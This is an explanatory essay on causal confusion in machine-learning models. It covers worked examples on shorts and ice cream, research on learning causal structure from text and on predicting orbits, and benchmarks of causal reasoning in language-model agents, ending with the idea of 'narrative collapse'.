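The text used to train a large language model mentions almost everything that people have thought worth recording, far more than the few variables a survey measures. In 2022 the machine-learning researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that even a large amount of varied data would not remove most causal ambiguity, at least for models that only minimise their average error on a fixed dataset. They expect such models to be *causally confused*, meaning mistaken about what causes what.

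### Shorts and ice cream

In Kirk and Krueger's example, someone tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun is out. A model sees the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a reader's comment on the argument, quotes their figures: on days when this person wears shorts, they buy ice cream 90% of the time if it is sunny and 25% of the time if it isn't. The right prediction for a shorts day then depends on s, the share of shorts days that are sunny:

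P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s)

Suppose that this share is 70% in one place and 20% in another, and that people in both places have the same habits.

| Training data | Sunny share of shorts days | Predicted chance of ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny place only | 70% | 70.5% |
| Both places equally | 45% | 54% |
| Cloudy place only | 20% | 38% |

A model trained only on data from the sunny place predicts far too much ice cream in the cloudy one. Adding data from the cloudy place lowers the prediction to 54%, which is wrong in both places. More data in the same proportions won't change that figure. The model can predict 70.5% in one place and 38% in the other only if its input indicates which place the data comes from.

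The problem so far is more a lack of information than causal confusion. Someone who understood perfectly how weather affects clothes and appetite, but didn't know the weather or the place, would also answer 54%.

Causal confusion matters when someone acts on the prediction. Suppose half of all days are sunny, people wear shorts on 70% of sunny days and 30% of other days, and clothes have no effect on purchases. Suppose also that people buy ice cream on 70.5% of shorts days and 44.5% of other days. An ice cream seller might conclude that giving away shorts would raise sales. But if everyone wore shorts every day, people would still buy ice cream on 57.5% of days, the same as before.

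Kirk and Krueger worry that developers train models on recorded data and then use them to make decisions. These decisions create situations that the data do not cover, where correlations that helped the model predict may no longer hold.

### Inferring the setting from context

A model that reads long inputs can often infer which place a text describes without a label. Suppose a text describes 20 earlier shorts days, with ice cream on 8 of them. This record is about 53 times as likely in the cloudy place as in the sunny one. If the two places were equally likely beforehand, the best prediction for the next shorts day is 39%, close to the correct 38%. Minimising the average error over many such texts rewards this inference, so Kirk and Krueger's claim that a model needs labels for its environments is too strong.

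*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* raises a similar objection, that a deep network could discover a hidden common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. In the discussion afterward, one of the two authors answered that a model can hypothesise such a variable, but that it takes labels or interventions to establish whether it is the right one. This hardly matters for prediction, because any variable that tracks the weather will do. It does matter for decisions, because a rival model in which shorts make people buy ice cream, and do so more often in some places than in others, fits the records from every place equally well.

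McCormick tested the value of labels with a simulation based on Mendel's peas. He trained small neural networks to predict the offspring of two plants, then tested them on a cross between a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one. In one condition, 60 networks saw only second-generation offspring. In the other, 60 networks also saw offspring from other crosses, with a label for the type of cross. Among networks with nearly the best test scores, the average disagreement fell from 0.095 to 0.029, where zero would mean identical predictions. The second condition added new crosses as well as labels, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

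### Experiments described in text

A fixed dataset can contain experimental results and causal claims as well as observations. Scientific papers report trials, textbooks state that the moon causes tides, and programmers describe changing one line of code and seeing a bug disappear. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that experimental results are still experimental data when someone only reads about them. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what follows from observations alone, so it doesn't directly limit a model that learns from text. But the only experiments in that text are ones people have run and written about, and many of its causal claims are false.

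Lampinen and colleagues also showed that a network can learn to experiment from fixed data. They generated random causal graphs on five variables, A to E. For each graph, an expert program set every variable in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the best intervention for raising one variable. The network learned to imitate the expert. In the training graphs, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, E depended most strongly on D, and the network had to discover this through its own experiments. It earned nearly the highest possible reward, and it matched the expert's choices more closely than several simple rules did, including ones based on correlations.

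The network had learned a procedure from its training data, and its own experiments supplied the information about the test graphs that the data lacked. The result is therefore consistent with the two-model argument, which is only that more of the same data cannot distinguish the models. The conditions were also favourable, because every training example contained a full set of experiments and the graphs were small and had no loops.

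Explanations can resolve an ambiguity even when nobody experiments. In another task, a network earned a reward for choosing the right object from a group. During training, the right object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so a rule based on any one of these features fitted the data. Some networks also had to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. In later tests, where a different object stood out on each feature, these networks chose by the feature their explanations had mentioned. An explanation of this kind would also have distinguished the sleep rule from the coffee rule in the first section.

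Lampinen and colleagues then gave a related task to a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They showed it four worked examples in which the answer depended on two of the three features. The model could then find the answer by experimenting when the third feature was relevant, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

Imitation can fail badly when hidden causes change. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) compares methods on simulated tasks such as guiding a humanoid through a maze. It reports that every method that used all the observed variables fell to nearly 0% success when the distribution of the hidden variables shifted. Versions that used causal assumptions to choose their inputs kept much more of their performance.

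### Compression and fine-tuning

Another hope is that large models will find the true causal structure because it gives the shortest description of varied data. In the ice cream example, the joint distribution of shorts and ice cream takes three numbers to describe in each place. A model in which the weather drives both needs four numbers for people's habits, which are the same everywhere, and one more per place for the share of sunny days. The weather model is therefore shorter when the data cover three or more places.

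| Places in the data | Separate table for each place | Weather as a hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 numbers | 5 numbers |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 300 | 104 |

The hidden cause makes the description longer when the data come from one place, however many days they cover, but shorter when they come from three or more. The benefit comes from differences between places, which fits McCormick's answer to people who expect scale to select the true mechanism. He agrees that larger datasets help when they add new environments, interventions or kinds of measurement, but not when they add more of the same. He also thinks researchers should state a preference for simplicity as an assumption, along with the alternatives it rules out.

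A model that has learned the true causal structure may still use misleading correlations, because both reduce its error on the training data.

Kirk and Krueger thought the biggest open question was whether fine-tuning could correct a causally confused model. More training of the same kind in a new place may only teach the model the correlations that hold there. A model can learn more by acting. For example, it could test whether shorts affect ice cream sales by giving away shorts on randomly chosen days and recording the sales. But it would discover its mistakes only by making them, which is dangerous if they are hard to reverse.

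The trading-crew experiment of Baines and colleagues gives some reason for optimism about fine-tuning, since changing 2% of the examples reversed one model's usual choice. But the researchers could write those examples because they already knew which two goals fit the original data.

There is little direct evidence that scale reduces causal confusion. The developer Player2 reports that deeper networks and more data reduced causal confusion in models that learn by imitation. A reader of its blog asked how Player2 had defined the "causality score" used to support this claim.

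### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Planetary motion is a good test of the compression argument, because one short formula accounts for every orbit. By Newton's law, the force between a sun and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is the maximum). They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance.

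A planet's path around a much heavier sun doesn't depend on the planet's own mass, so an orbit alone cannot determine the force. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to account for within each orbit. With a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

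Their results for the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Networks that had learned to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. Training to predict the next move does little to make a network distinguish such boards.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the data format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to compute. In a smaller test, more data improved the network's map of space, but with diminishing returns, and using fewer bins helped more.

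Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could see. The table shows how accurately a linear formula could read two kinds of quantity from a network's internal activity:

| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
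|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, a network can hardly avoid computing the force, because for short time steps

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

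The networks that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because an ellipse drawn through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by test error would therefore have picked Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. They speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations. They examined the networks' internal activity and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unclear whether their force-computing networks would have passed it.

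Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten force values, without hinting that the values were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models had surely been trained on text about Newton's law. Evidently, a model can learn a law from text and still not recognise when it applies.

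### Causal reasoning in language models

Researchers use tests with unfamiliar variables to separate causal reasoning from remembered facts. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reviews several of these tests. In Corr2Cause, a model has to decide what a list of correlations implies about causes. Seventeen language models did about as well as guessing. Fine-tuned models scored highly until researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions. Accuracy also dropped sharply on another test, built from news that the models had not seen in training. The two tests date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

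*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) includes much newer models. It reports these scores on 1,200 computer-generated questions from a benchmark called CounterBench, using a one-word prompt for the GPT models:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with medium reasoning | 52.1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B after fine-tuning | 71.5% |
| Random forest | 79.1% |

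Guessing would give about 50%. A random forest is a collection of simple decision trees that doesn't model cause and effect, so its lead suggests that many of the questions can be answered from superficial features. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because language models were producing new mathematical proofs by 2026 and it would be odd if they could only guess about small causal systems. The prompt or the questions may partly explain those scores.

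*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic test. It had 30 language-model agents design drones to survive dangerous missions. Each agent could send out 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design. In one scenario, a working antenna helps enemies detect the drone, and bad weather often destroys antennas. Most surviving drones therefore have damaged antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes its drones less likely to survive.

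The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, had a survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the agents' written reports. Larger reasoning budgets did not consistently improve results, and better software around the models raised survival without improving the explanations. Agents also abandoned correct designs they had already found.

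The gap in survival probably overstates the agents' reasoning errors. Chen and colleagues calculated the best designs from the true equations, whereas an agent that splits its drones evenly tests them in batches of 20, where a survival rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The explanation scores are more worrying. Of the four qualities graded, only causal reasoning predicted whether a design's success in exploration would carry over to the final test.

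Language-model agents can plan and run a series of experiments by themselves, but in these games they seldom worked out why a design succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 is now about a year old, and its stronger successors may do better.

### One story where several fit

Suppose the airport from the first section asks a language model why bad sleepers are so often anxious. It might answer that lost sleep makes it harder to regulate emotions, so night flights will make people anxious. This answer could sound plausible, but the survey also fits two other causal models in which the flights would have no such effect.

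McCormick calls this *narrative collapse*, meaning reducing a set of compatible explanations to one story that seems better supported than it is. People do this too. Many doctors long blamed epidemics on bad air, which fitted the evidence because foul-smelling places did have more disease. McCormick worries that language models make such stories quick and easy to produce. Follow-up questions can make the problem worse, because a model that has already given one mechanism may keep elaborating on it.

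A longer list of causes is not enough to avoid the problem. One would also need to know which explanations exclude each other, what each predicts about the airport's flights, and which experiment would distinguish them. McCormick suggests testing whether language models preserve this information, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how often they lose it.

One objection he discusses is that existing methods for measuring uncertainty, such as comparing the answers of many models, already deal with the problem. He replies that these methods mostly measure uncertainty about predictions. All three models of the sleep survey predict that 80% of bad sleepers are anxious, so the airport would get no warning from a perfectly calibrated figure of 80%.

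Another objection is that useful science often proceeds without identifying a mechanism. McCormick agrees, and asks only that people label partial evidence as partial. He also accepts that one explanation is enough when every explanation that fits the data gives the same answer to the question being asked. For example, any of the three models would work if the airport only wanted to guess which residents are anxious today.

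He partly accepts another objection, that narrative collapse is a fault of the interface rather than a scientific problem. A system could list the compatible explanations, state the assumptions behind each and propose a test to distinguish them, and he recommends building systems that do. If language models reliably did this, his case against them would be weaker, but all three models would still fit the survey.
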